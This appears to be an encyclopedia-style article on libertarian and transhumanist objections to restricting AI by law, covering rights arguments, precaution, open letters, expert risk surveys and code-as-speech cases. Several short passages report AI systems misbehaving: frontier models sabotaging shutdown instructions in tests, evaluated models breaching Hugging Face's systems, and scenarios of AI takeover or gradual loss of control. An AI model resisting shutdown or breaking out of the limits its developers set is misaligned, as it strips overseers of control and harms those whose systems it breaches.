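# Libertarian and transhumanist objections to restricting AI development by state force

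## What the dispute is about

Proposals to slow, license or ban advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the state's power to punish people who disobey. Two groups have objected on principle to using that power. Libertarians, who give individual liberty and property strong priority over other political aims, hold that such rules wrong the people they bind or do more harm than the technology would. Transhumanists, who want people to be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, hold that the rules would take away that freedom and lead to deaths that faster progress could have prevented. The groups share some members and history, but they start from different premises and can disagree about a given law.

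### Advanced AI and the ways to restrict it

Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power is known in the field as "compute". Lawmakers are interested in compute because big data centres are expensive and hard to hide, unlike a file of code. Much of the worry is about future superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Those who fear it most regard it as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as when people survive but can never again govern their own affairs.

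Coercive state action means rules with fines, seizure, prison or military force behind them. A company that promises to test its models and then does so is acting voluntarily; a company that tests because it would otherwise pay a fine is not. The main forms of restriction, from the least forceful to the most, are these:

1. Disclosure: developers must publish or report facts about their models, such as safety plans and accidents.
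2. Compulsory testing: developers must check a model for dangerous abilities, or let outsiders check it.
3. Licensing: nobody may train or release certain models without official permission.
4. A pause: the law halts development above some level of capability or compute for a limited time.
5. A ban: the law forbids a kind of AI, such as superintelligence, with no date for lifting the prohibition.
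6. A treaty enforced by arms: states agree on a pause or a ban and threaten violators with military attack in the last resort.

The order is rough. A licence that no applicant can obtain amounts to a ban, and even a disclosure law is coercive, since anyone who refuses to report faces a penalty. But licensing and the measures after it differ in kind from the earlier ones because they impose prior restraint, which means they forbid an activity, or require permission for it, before it has harmed anyone.

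### Libertarianism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes a family of views on which justice strictly limits coercion. The state may force people to respect one another's rights, but not to serve the good of society or even their own good. Libertarians usually count many economic regulations, including licensing laws, as unjustified coercion on these grounds. They also hold governments to essentially the same moral rules as individuals, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*. By that standard, if your neighbour may not padlock your laboratory because your research worries him, holding office does not by itself entitle an official to do so.

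The word "libertarian" began on the left. The French communist anarchist Joseph Déjacque used *libertaire* for his position in 1857, and a century later American defenders of free markets, such as the economist Murray Rothbard, adopted the English form. They took their ideas mostly from older liberal writers, above all John Locke and Adam Smith. Today's left-libertarians accept strong rights over one's own person but think that natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way, so those who take more than their share owe the others compensation.

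In disputes about AI, it matters whether a libertarian argues from rights or from consequences. The argument from rights goes back to Locke, who held that each person owns himself and therefore his labour, and that no one ought to harm another in "life, liberty, or possessions". Robert Nozick gave the argument its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as side-constraints, which limit what people may do however good their goal. On this view, showing that a ban on some AI research would leave most people better off is not enough to justify it, because the ban may still use some people for the benefit of others without their consent. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick did not want to rule out overriding rights to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", which is roughly what people who fear superintelligence have in mind.

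Libertarians who argue from consequences defend free markets and small government because they expect better results from them. One of their main reasons comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of local circumstances, needs and skills is scattered among millions of people and changes all the time, so no central authority can gather it and act on it, whereas people who are free to act can each use the part they have. A second reason comes from public choice, the branch of economics that explains government action by the interests of officials, voters and lobbies. If a rule greatly benefits a few firms and harms everyone else only slightly, the firms will fight for it and hardly anyone will oppose it, so bad rules pass and are then hard to repeal.

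Arguments of this second kind depend on facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they seem unlikely to support a complete libertarianism, since governments can probably do better than the market in some cases, and that they are fragile wherever a little coercion would do a great deal of good. Someone who opposes AI licensing only because regulators are clumsy ought to change their mind if the danger proves large enough and the regulators good enough, but a person who considers licensing a violation of rights need not, unless they also accept an exception for catastrophe.

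Libertarians also disagree about how much state there should be. Nozick and the novelist Ayn Rand defended a minimal state limited to police, courts and an army. Anarcho-capitalists such as Rothbard would abolish government and leave protection and law to competing private firms. Classical liberals such as Hayek share the trust in markets but accept a larger state that supplies some public goods, meaning benefits such as national defence that are hard to sell to one person at a time.

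These positions lead to different answers on AI. Anarcho-capitalists have to reject any state regulator, though they need not reject all use of force in self-defence. Defenders of the minimal state can accept police action against someone who is about to violate the rights of others, so their answer depends largely on whether building a dangerous AI counts as doing that. Classical liberals can most easily accept some regulation, because they could treat protection against a catastrophe as another public good and ask whether the government is competent to provide it.

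### Transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, but the organised movement developed later, largely in California. In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, founded the magazine *Extropy* with a fellow student, Tom Morrow. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. The Extropy Institute followed in 1992. Its conferences and email list drew people interested in longer lives, space settlement, intelligent machines and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) credits More with the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense.

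Early Extropians were libertarians almost as a matter of doctrine. The fifth of *The Extropian Principles*, "Spontaneous Order", called for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes", and in 1991 their magazine ran essays on law without a state. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, traces the principle to Hayek and Rand and reports that Extropians saw the state as a threat to their self-transformation. He adds that members of their email list sometimes discussed the catastrophes that new technologies might cause, but generally dismissed them as easy to remedy or acceptable given the rewards.

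More moved away from this position, but many of his followers kept it. More (1998) told other Extropians in *Extropian Principles 3.0* that he was replacing "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", a principle that opposes authoritarian control and favours the rule of law. Hughes cites an early 2002 poll of the Extropians' email list in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists. The poll covered only that list, which was more than 80% male and mostly under 30, and Hughes was a critic of its politics. The figure is therefore a better guide to the Extropians of that time than to transhumanists in general, whom it represents poorly.

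By then there was a second organisation, the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded in 1998 for transhumanists of all political views. Its founding declaration is more careful about danger. It defends a moral right to use technology to extend one's mental and physical capacities, and says that openness to new technology serves people better than attempts to ban it. It says it would be tragic to lose the benefits through "technophobia and unnecessary prohibitions", but also tragic if intelligent life went extinct through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. A transhumanist could cite the declaration on either side of an argument about AI.

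James Hughes, a sociologist, developed what he called democratic transhumanism, which combines the aim of remaking the human condition with social democratic economics. According to Bostrom, it differs from Extropian transhumanism mainly in the role it gives government. Hughes wants the state to regulate new technologies for safety and to make sure that the benefits reach everyone, including people who are neither rich nor technically skilled.

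### Where the two traditions meet and part

Libertarians and transhumanists both defend the individual's authority over their own body and mind. A libertarian who believes in self-ownership will say that an adult may take an experimental drug or have a chip implanted, and that the state should not prevent it. A transhumanist will say the same, more enthusiastically. Both groups opposed earlier calls to ban cloning and genetic engineering. Their opponents in those disputes included bioconservatives, who object to using technology to extend human capacities or alter human biology.

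Beyond that, their interests diverge. Libertarianism is a thesis about what the state may do, and it leaves open what is worth doing. A devout libertarian might find copying a mind into a computer repellent and still oppose a law against it. Many libertarians have no interest in human enhancement, so losing the chance of a longer life or a better brain plays no part in their objection to AI rules. For transhumanists, that loss is nearly the whole objection. They care about what people will be able to become, so they can favour public funding for research on ageing, which a strict libertarian regards as spending stolen money. They can also favour safety rules if they think an AI accident would end the transhumanist project for good.

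Libertarians and transhumanists share the view that people have authority over their own bodies. This view supports the familiar argument for letting someone take an untested drug, since they mainly risk their own life. It does not obviously cover a company that trains a superintelligence, because the training may endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

### The precautionary principle

Supporters of restriction often draw on the precautionary principle from environmental law, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, counted at least twenty definitions of the principle, ranging from weak to strong and not all compatible with one another.

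The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The claim is modest because it covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures, and it rules out one excuse for delay without requiring any particular action.

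A strong version of the precautionary principle came out of the 1998 Wingspread Conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met to define it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares the two texts. The Wingspread text covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. Under it, precautionary measures should be taken, and whoever wants to carry out the activity bears the burden of proof.

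Applied to AI, the weak version means that a legislature should not reject a testing law merely because no one has yet shown that a model can cause a catastrophe. The strong version could require a developer to show that a new system will be safe before training it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he calls the weak version a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will act. He objects that the strong version forbids everything, because restriction creates risks too. If a regulator holds back a new medicine until its safety is beyond doubt, some patients will die of the disease in the meantime. A principle that prohibits any step with a possible risk to health would therefore prohibit the regulation as well as the medicine. Sunstein thinks people overlook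 this because they weigh losses from something new more heavily than gains they never receive.

That is a good argument against the strong principle as a general rule, and transhumanists make much the same point about delays to AI, but it does not show that any particular restriction is unwise. Sunstein says that even a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and he recommends considering the risks on every side. Accepting precaution also does not commit anyone to a ban. Following the lawyer Richard Stewart, Sunstein lists versions of the principle that require a margin of safety, the best available technology or outright prohibition, and he adds that another version could require only disclosure. Max More later proposed a rival, the proactionary principle, which protects the freedom to innovate and takes into account the harms of restriction as well as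 the risks of innovation.

### Danger without coercion, and other opponents

Neither tradition requires its members to think AI is safe. A libertarian can believe that superintelligence may well kill everyone and still hold that the state has no right to forbid its development, or that a state with the power to forbid it would be worse. Such a person might refuse to work for an AI company, urge others to refuse, or look to contracts and insurance for protection. Libertarians tend to be hopeful about what people can arrange without the state, including goods that most others expect only a government to provide.

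Conversely, many people oppose AI rules without objecting to state force in general. A company may fight a testing law because the tests would delay its product. An official may oppose a pause for fear that China would use the time to overtake the United States, yet support subsidies, export controls and military contracts, all of which a strict libertarian would condemn. If China credibly agreed to the same pause, the official would have much less reason to object, while a libertarian who objects on grounds of rights would oppose the pause in both countries.

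People can also support regulation out of self-interest. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who invoked precaution against genetically modified crops, which their American competitors were far more likely to grow.

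## The case for restricting advanced AI by law

The case for restricting advanced AI does not need the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein rejects. Its more careful defenders do not claim that any possible harm is a reason to stop. They claim that this danger has particular features which together justify the use of law. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People may lose control of very capable AI systems.
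2. Such a failure could be irreversible.
3. The danger falls mostly on people who never agreed to it.
4. Competition prevents any one developer from stopping alone.
5. Therefore only binding rules on all developers can reduce the danger enough.

Developers train frontier models on huge amounts of data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so they cannot be sure in advance what a model will do. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on American opinion, cites controlled tests in which frontier models sabotaged instructions to shut down. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's own disclosure (2026). OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The breach is good evidence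 that models at a leading company can get past the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence that people could not regain control, since both companies investigated and responded.

The premise that people could irreversibly lose control of AI rests on reasoning, because there is no known case of it. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its accidents. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the cause and the next design avoids it. If a superintelligence killed most of humanity or took over human institutions, people would no longer be able to make such corrections. Many opponents of AI rules favour permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms when they appear, but this works only if people can still deal with the harms afterwards.

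MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers some evidence about consent. It surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, from fraud to weapons, using the Delphi method, in which panel members usually answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The experts judged users and the general public most vulnerable, and held developers of general-purpose models and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks. Aviation and medicine have the same split, and compulsory standards and liability there give the responsible parties a reason to care about the people exposed. The lack of consent is clearer for superintelligence, because nobody has asked most of the world's population whether to build it.

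The MIT researchers also argue that everyone benefits from safety, while a developer who slows down to invest in it loses ground to competitors. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless promised to halt or pause if their technology outruns their safeguards, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back up its promise. Competition probably makes restraint harder, but it does not rule out all restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of defenders. That decision covered only the model's release, and Anthropic went on developing models.

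Even if all four premises are true, they show only that one company's restraint is not enough. A defender of AI law must also argue that binding rules would reduce the danger, that milder arrangements such as liability or agreements between developers would not work as well, and that the rules would do less harm than they prevent. A libertarian or transhumanist who grants that AI is dangerous can still dispute these unstated premises.

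### Testing rules and bans

People who accept the argument want different laws. Under the mainstream proposal, developers would have to disclose their safety plans, test their most capable models before release and report serious incidents, and the government could block a model it finds dangerous. Development would continue unless officials had a reason to stop a particular model. Those who want a pause or a ban would instead stop development above some level and let it resume, if ever, only when someone has shown that it is safe. A testing law depends on testers recognising a dangerous model in time, so anyone who doubts that they can has a reason to prefer a ban.

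In 2026 most American voters appear to hold the mainstream position. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and made them choose between pairs of policies:

| Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

Under the standards option, companies would have to build in protections against extreme risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons and AI that evades human control. The ban would cover all systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Many voters who would accept a ban do so only when the alternative is no rules at all. The respondents came from opt-in online panels, which makes the exact percentages less certain, but the gaps are far larger than the stated margin of error of 4.2 points.

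The MIT researchers also conclude that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. Some people who regard talk of extinction as fantasy agree that rules are needed. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion argues at length against a superintelligence ban but still supports having independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

The campaign for a pause or ban has fewer supporters, and they disagree about timing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Andrea Miotti, whose proposal the Persuasion essay answers, wants an international treaty, and other advocates have drafted one with enforcement provisions. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues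 for pausing as soon as possible rather than waiting until AI reaches human level. Supporters of waiting think AI will not be catastrophically dangerous before then and could help with safety research in the meantime.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The first widely known demand for a pause was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop voluntarily. Its 31,810 signatories include Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did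 not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

The labs did not pause, and developers have long since surpassed GPT-4. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), describes the pause letter as a call for prior restraint. He did not sign it but was at first glad it existed. He now thinks he was wrong to be glad, because opponents have used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause.

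In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. They risked little by signing, since it included no call for legislation.

The October 2025 statement falls between the two. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition should stay in place until two conditions hold:

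1. scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and
2. there is "strong public buy-in".

By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, about 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety and counted five Nobel laureates among them. They include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed.

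Of the statement's two conditions, scientific consensus concerns danger and public buy-in concerns consent. The prohibition would therefore continue even if every expert thought superintelligence safe and most of the public simply disliked it. The statement also does not specify how much agreement is enough or who would judge it. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the statement, said he could not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe", and that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a child labour law is far easier to carry out.

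Tegmark's reply works as a defence of signing, since people can agree on an aim before they agree on the means, but it does not address the libertarian objection to the means. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that if superintelligence is still far off, as some critics believe, a ban limited to superintelligence would not affect AI development for years. But the same reasoning implies that the ban would affect development a great deal once the best systems came close to superintelligence.

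The organisers released a poll with the statement. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% of 2,000 American adults said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The poll also found that 73% supported strong regulation and 12% opposed it. Only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible.

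An organisation that campaigns for a ban ran this poll, but the AI Policy Institute later found similar support: 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. In the same survey, 21% chose a ban over mandatory standards, but that ban covered every system more powerful than today's, not just superintelligence, and voters had a strong alternative. Together, the polls suggest that most Americans want companies to hold back from smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, and would let other development continue under rules.

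### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The latest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which has more than 300 AI experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and some 1,400 members of the public. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panel members answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One asked how likely it is that a catastrophe caused by AI will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median experts answered:

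| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The long-run risk differs fivefold between them, so it matters which is closer to the truth, and there is some evidence for the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts from an earlier round in April and May. The median expert in that round expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluation group METR reported that an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours. Software is only part of what the rapid scenario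 requires, but progress there was ahead of the experts' schedule.

The panel thought a smaller disaster much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June answers came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

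In the panel's April and May round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Someone can consistently expect AI to do good on the whole and still give it a 10% chance of killing hundreds of millions of people. But anyone who cites the experts' fears in favour of a ban should also account for the benefits they expect a ban to delay.

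Experts in the MIT study judged that 18 of the 24 kinds of risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments took no extra precautions. A catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. A single very destructive hurricane can cost $100 billion. The result supports rules against many kinds of serious harm, but it has little bearing on the probability of extinction.

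For extinction the largest body of opinion is older. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those invited. The organisers assigned each respondent at random to one of three questions:

- the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species";
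- the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome;
- the probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years.

The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which suggests that the result isn't just due to worried researchers being more likely to reply. The wording is a bigger problem because it combines death with disempowerment, and AI Impacts notes signs that many respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind. The answers therefore don't show that AI researchers think there is a 5% chance that everyone will die.

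Estimates also vary widely from person to person. In an earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI to discuss it. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, these figures do not represent expert opinion in general, but they show that well-informed people can differ by a factor of more than 160. The form of the question affects the answers too. AI Impacts mentions an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

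*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI forecasts shouldn't be taken seriously without seeing the evidence, just as nobody would accept two people's word that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. AI Impacts replies that every policy, including leaving a technology alone, depends on some guess about the future. Both points seem right. The surveys are good evidence that serious concern is common among people who know the field, but they are a poor basis for calculating how many years of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

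### Failed prophecies and other sceptical replies

Libertarians have often answered the warnings by pointing to earlier ones. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), published in the leading libertarian magazine Reason, Ronald Bailey replied to the pause letter with a list of failed forecasts. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds against humanity surviving the century at about three to one. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75% of animal species to die out before 2000, and the geologist Colin Campbell feared war and perhaps extinction after oil production peaked around 2022. Bailey concluded that people are terrible at foresight, that the letter's terms would require nearly perfect foresight before anyone could proceed, and that developers should keep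 learning by trial and error.

The list is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but a much weaker reason to distrust modest probabilities. Russell gave humanity a 25% chance of surviving, while someone who put the risk at 10% would have given it 90%. Humanity's survival favours the lower estimate of risk by 90 to 25, or 3.6 to 1. But it favours a forecaster who says 1% over one who says 10% by only 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. Most of the experts in the recent surveys give figures in the lower range, and decades without a catastrophe are little help in choosing between those figures.

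Bailey's list also cannot show how often warnings come true, because he picked forecasts that had failed and left out the accurate ones. A list of past extinction forecasts can contain only failures, since no one would be left to record a success. That does not excuse Ehrlich's forecasts of famine, which plenty of people would have survived to report. His case also helps Bailey because innovation averted much of the harm, with the famines failing to arrive partly because farmers planted higher-yielding wheat and rice. But farmers could try new seeds and discard the bad ones, and advocates of precaution dispute that AI developers will always get a second try.

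Part of Bailey's case is also out of date. He observed that GPT-4 could reason only when prompted, and he quoted the economist Robin Hanson's advice to wait until AI showed new ways of failing before designing rules to address them. Models now carry out long tasks with little direction, and the Hugging Face breach is the kind of failure Hanson was willing to wait for. Hanson's 2023 advice was against designing controls too early, so it is weaker support for opposing them in late 2026.

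Hanson also argues that an AI takeover is unlikely. In the scenario he finds most common, one AI improves suddenly and enormously, its abilities grow in every area, and the project that built it keeps the advance to itself for a long time. Each of these is rare in the history of technology, and the combination is rarer still. The AI must then become an agent with its own goals, and its values must change radically. Its owners must also fail to notice these changes, even though they test and monitor the AI as a very profitable product. If each step is improbable given the ones before, the whole scenario is very improbable.

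This is a strong objection to that story, but people could lose control in other ways. Without a sudden leap or a secret project, many companies might gradually hand over decisions to AI systems that they only partly understand. The Hugging Face breach gives some reason to doubt that testing and monitoring will keep models within their limits, though it does not show that a model's values had changed.

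The Persuasion essay argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. Someone could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use it to develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps a universal one. It might also help with asteroids, runaway climate change and the collapse of supply chains or power grids. If so, a ban could increase the total risk of catastrophe.

The panel's June forecasts do not support the idea that fast AI progress would make other catastrophes rarer, although that is possible. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5 points for everything else. In the slow scenario, AI accounted for 2%, or roughly 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5 points. This calculation is crude, because medians cannot strictly be subtracted and divided like this. The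 experts do clearly expect fast progress to make AI catastrophes more common.

The essay's argument is also stronger against some restrictions than others. A pause on every model stronger than today's could delay a vaccine that such a model would have helped find. A ban on superintelligence alone would still let researchers use any weaker model, and would keep them from developing the vaccine only if designing it required superintelligence.

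## The objection from individual rights

Libertarians who argue from rights think the state must establish what a developer has done to deserve a fine or a prison sentence before it weighs the possible outcomes of a pause, such as a lost vaccine or a prevented catastrophe. In their view, a company that trains a model without permission has not robbed, injured or deceived anyone. The company should answer for any harm the model later causes, but punishing it before then would be using force against someone peaceful.

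### From self-ownership to a right to train AI

The argument derives property rights from Locke's idea of self-ownership. In *For a New Liberty* (1973), Rothbard held that people come to own unowned things by working on them, and that ownership then passes from one person to another by gift or trade. Nozick likewise judged a holding mainly by how its owner acquired it. Under either account, a company that bought its chips and pays for its building and electricity owns its compute, and the state needs as good a reason to interfere with the chips as it would to interfere with a farmer's tools.

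Training a model means running a very long series of calculations that adjust the numbers inside it, which in itself harms nobody outside the building. A data centre can be noisy, and developers have trained models on books without their authors' consent, but neither complaint is a reason to forbid the calculations. A neighbour or an author can sue, and many libertarians reject copyright anyway.

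The next step in the argument is the non-aggression principle, which allows force only against those who start force or fraud. Rothbard defined aggression as starting the use or threat of physical violence against someone's person or property. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) he added that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" to justify force in response. By that standard, you may use force against a man who points a gun at you but not against one who has only bought a gun. A company training a model looks more like the buyer, because any harm would come later, through events that may never happen. This step assumes that creating a risk is not itself aggression, which other libertarians dispute.

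A defender of AI law might reply that governments have a right to use force that private people lack. The philosopher Michael Huemer disputes this in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). He imagines a villager who catches vandals at gunpoint, locks them in his basement, and then demands payment from his neighbours, threatening to lock up anyone who refuses. Nearly everyone would call him a criminal, but governments do much the same when they police and tax. Huemer considers the usual explanations of the difference, including consent, democratic votes and good results, and concludes that none of them gives the state a general right to command.

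If all these steps are sound, prior restraint on AI is unjust. Under a licensing law, the state threatens to punish developers for doing calculations on their own machines, even if the calculations have hurt nobody and never will. Current opponents of AI rules tend to put the point more gently. In *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, calls lawful access to computing "a natural extension of rights we already possess", not a privilege for government to grant. But it accepts whatever regulation is necessary to protect the public, which a strict follower of Rothbard would not.

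The strict argument rules out disclosure laws as well as bans, since a company that keeps quiet about its models has not attacked anyone either. It also rules out requiring permits for buildings or approval for new medicines. Anarcho-capitalists accept these conclusions, but most people do not, and they can reasonably take them as evidence that one of the premises is too strong.

Huemer is less absolute than Rothbard. He thinks that if a lifeboat is sinking and the other passengers refuse to bail out the water, you may force them to do it. But the emergency justifies only the force it requires, so you may not go on to make them do other things. Someone who accepts this could support an AI ban, provided that the danger is real, the ban would work and no milder measure would be enough. But everyone in the lifeboat can see the water, whereas people disagree about whether AI is dangerous, and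 the example doesn't show how sure someone must be of a danger before using force.

### Source code as speech

American courts enforce the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which protects free speech, but not the non-aggression principle. They treat prior restraint, which means restricting speech before it is made, with great suspicion. If computer code is speech, a law that requires a licence for it is vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

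The best-known case on this point concerned encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department and asked whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials classed the program as a munition and told him he needed one. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 he won in a federal appeals court by two votes to one.

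In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) explained that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot use it until another program has translated it. Cryptographers express their ideas in source code much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine. Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection merely because it also has a practical function. Otherwise, she pointed out, the government could restrain ordinary talk as soon as computers began to respond to spoken commands.

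She also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license and faced no deadline once they had referred an application to the President, and that rejected applicants could not go to court. Judge T. G. Nelson dissented, arguing that exporting encryption code is more like shipping a tool than publishing an article, because most people who want the code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading it.

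The court withdrew the ruling later in 1999 to rehear the case before more judges, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order that barred a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

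Frontier AI resembles Bernstein's program only in part. Engineers write and read the code that trains a model, and a law requiring a licence to publish that code would be much like the encryption rules. The model consists mainly of weights, the hundreds of billions of numbers that training produces. Nobody wrote them, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing, so Fletcher's main reason for protecting source code does not obviously extend to them. She also stressed that much software is surely not expressive. No court appears to have decided whether model weights or model training count as speech.

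Even if both are speech, a licensing law might survive, because a legislature could write an AI licence that meets the conditions Fletcher applied. The Supreme Court set those conditions in a 1965 case about film censorship: the restraint must be brief, a judge must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case.

### Rulings on what AI systems produce

Judges have said more about the output of AI models. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot had talked with a 14-year-old boy before he killed himself. The company asked her to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She refused, saying she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. But she let the company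 invoke its users' right to receive that output. By contrast, a Georgia state court had suggested that chatbot output could be expressive, according to Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025). The Florida case later settled, so no higher court reviewed the order.

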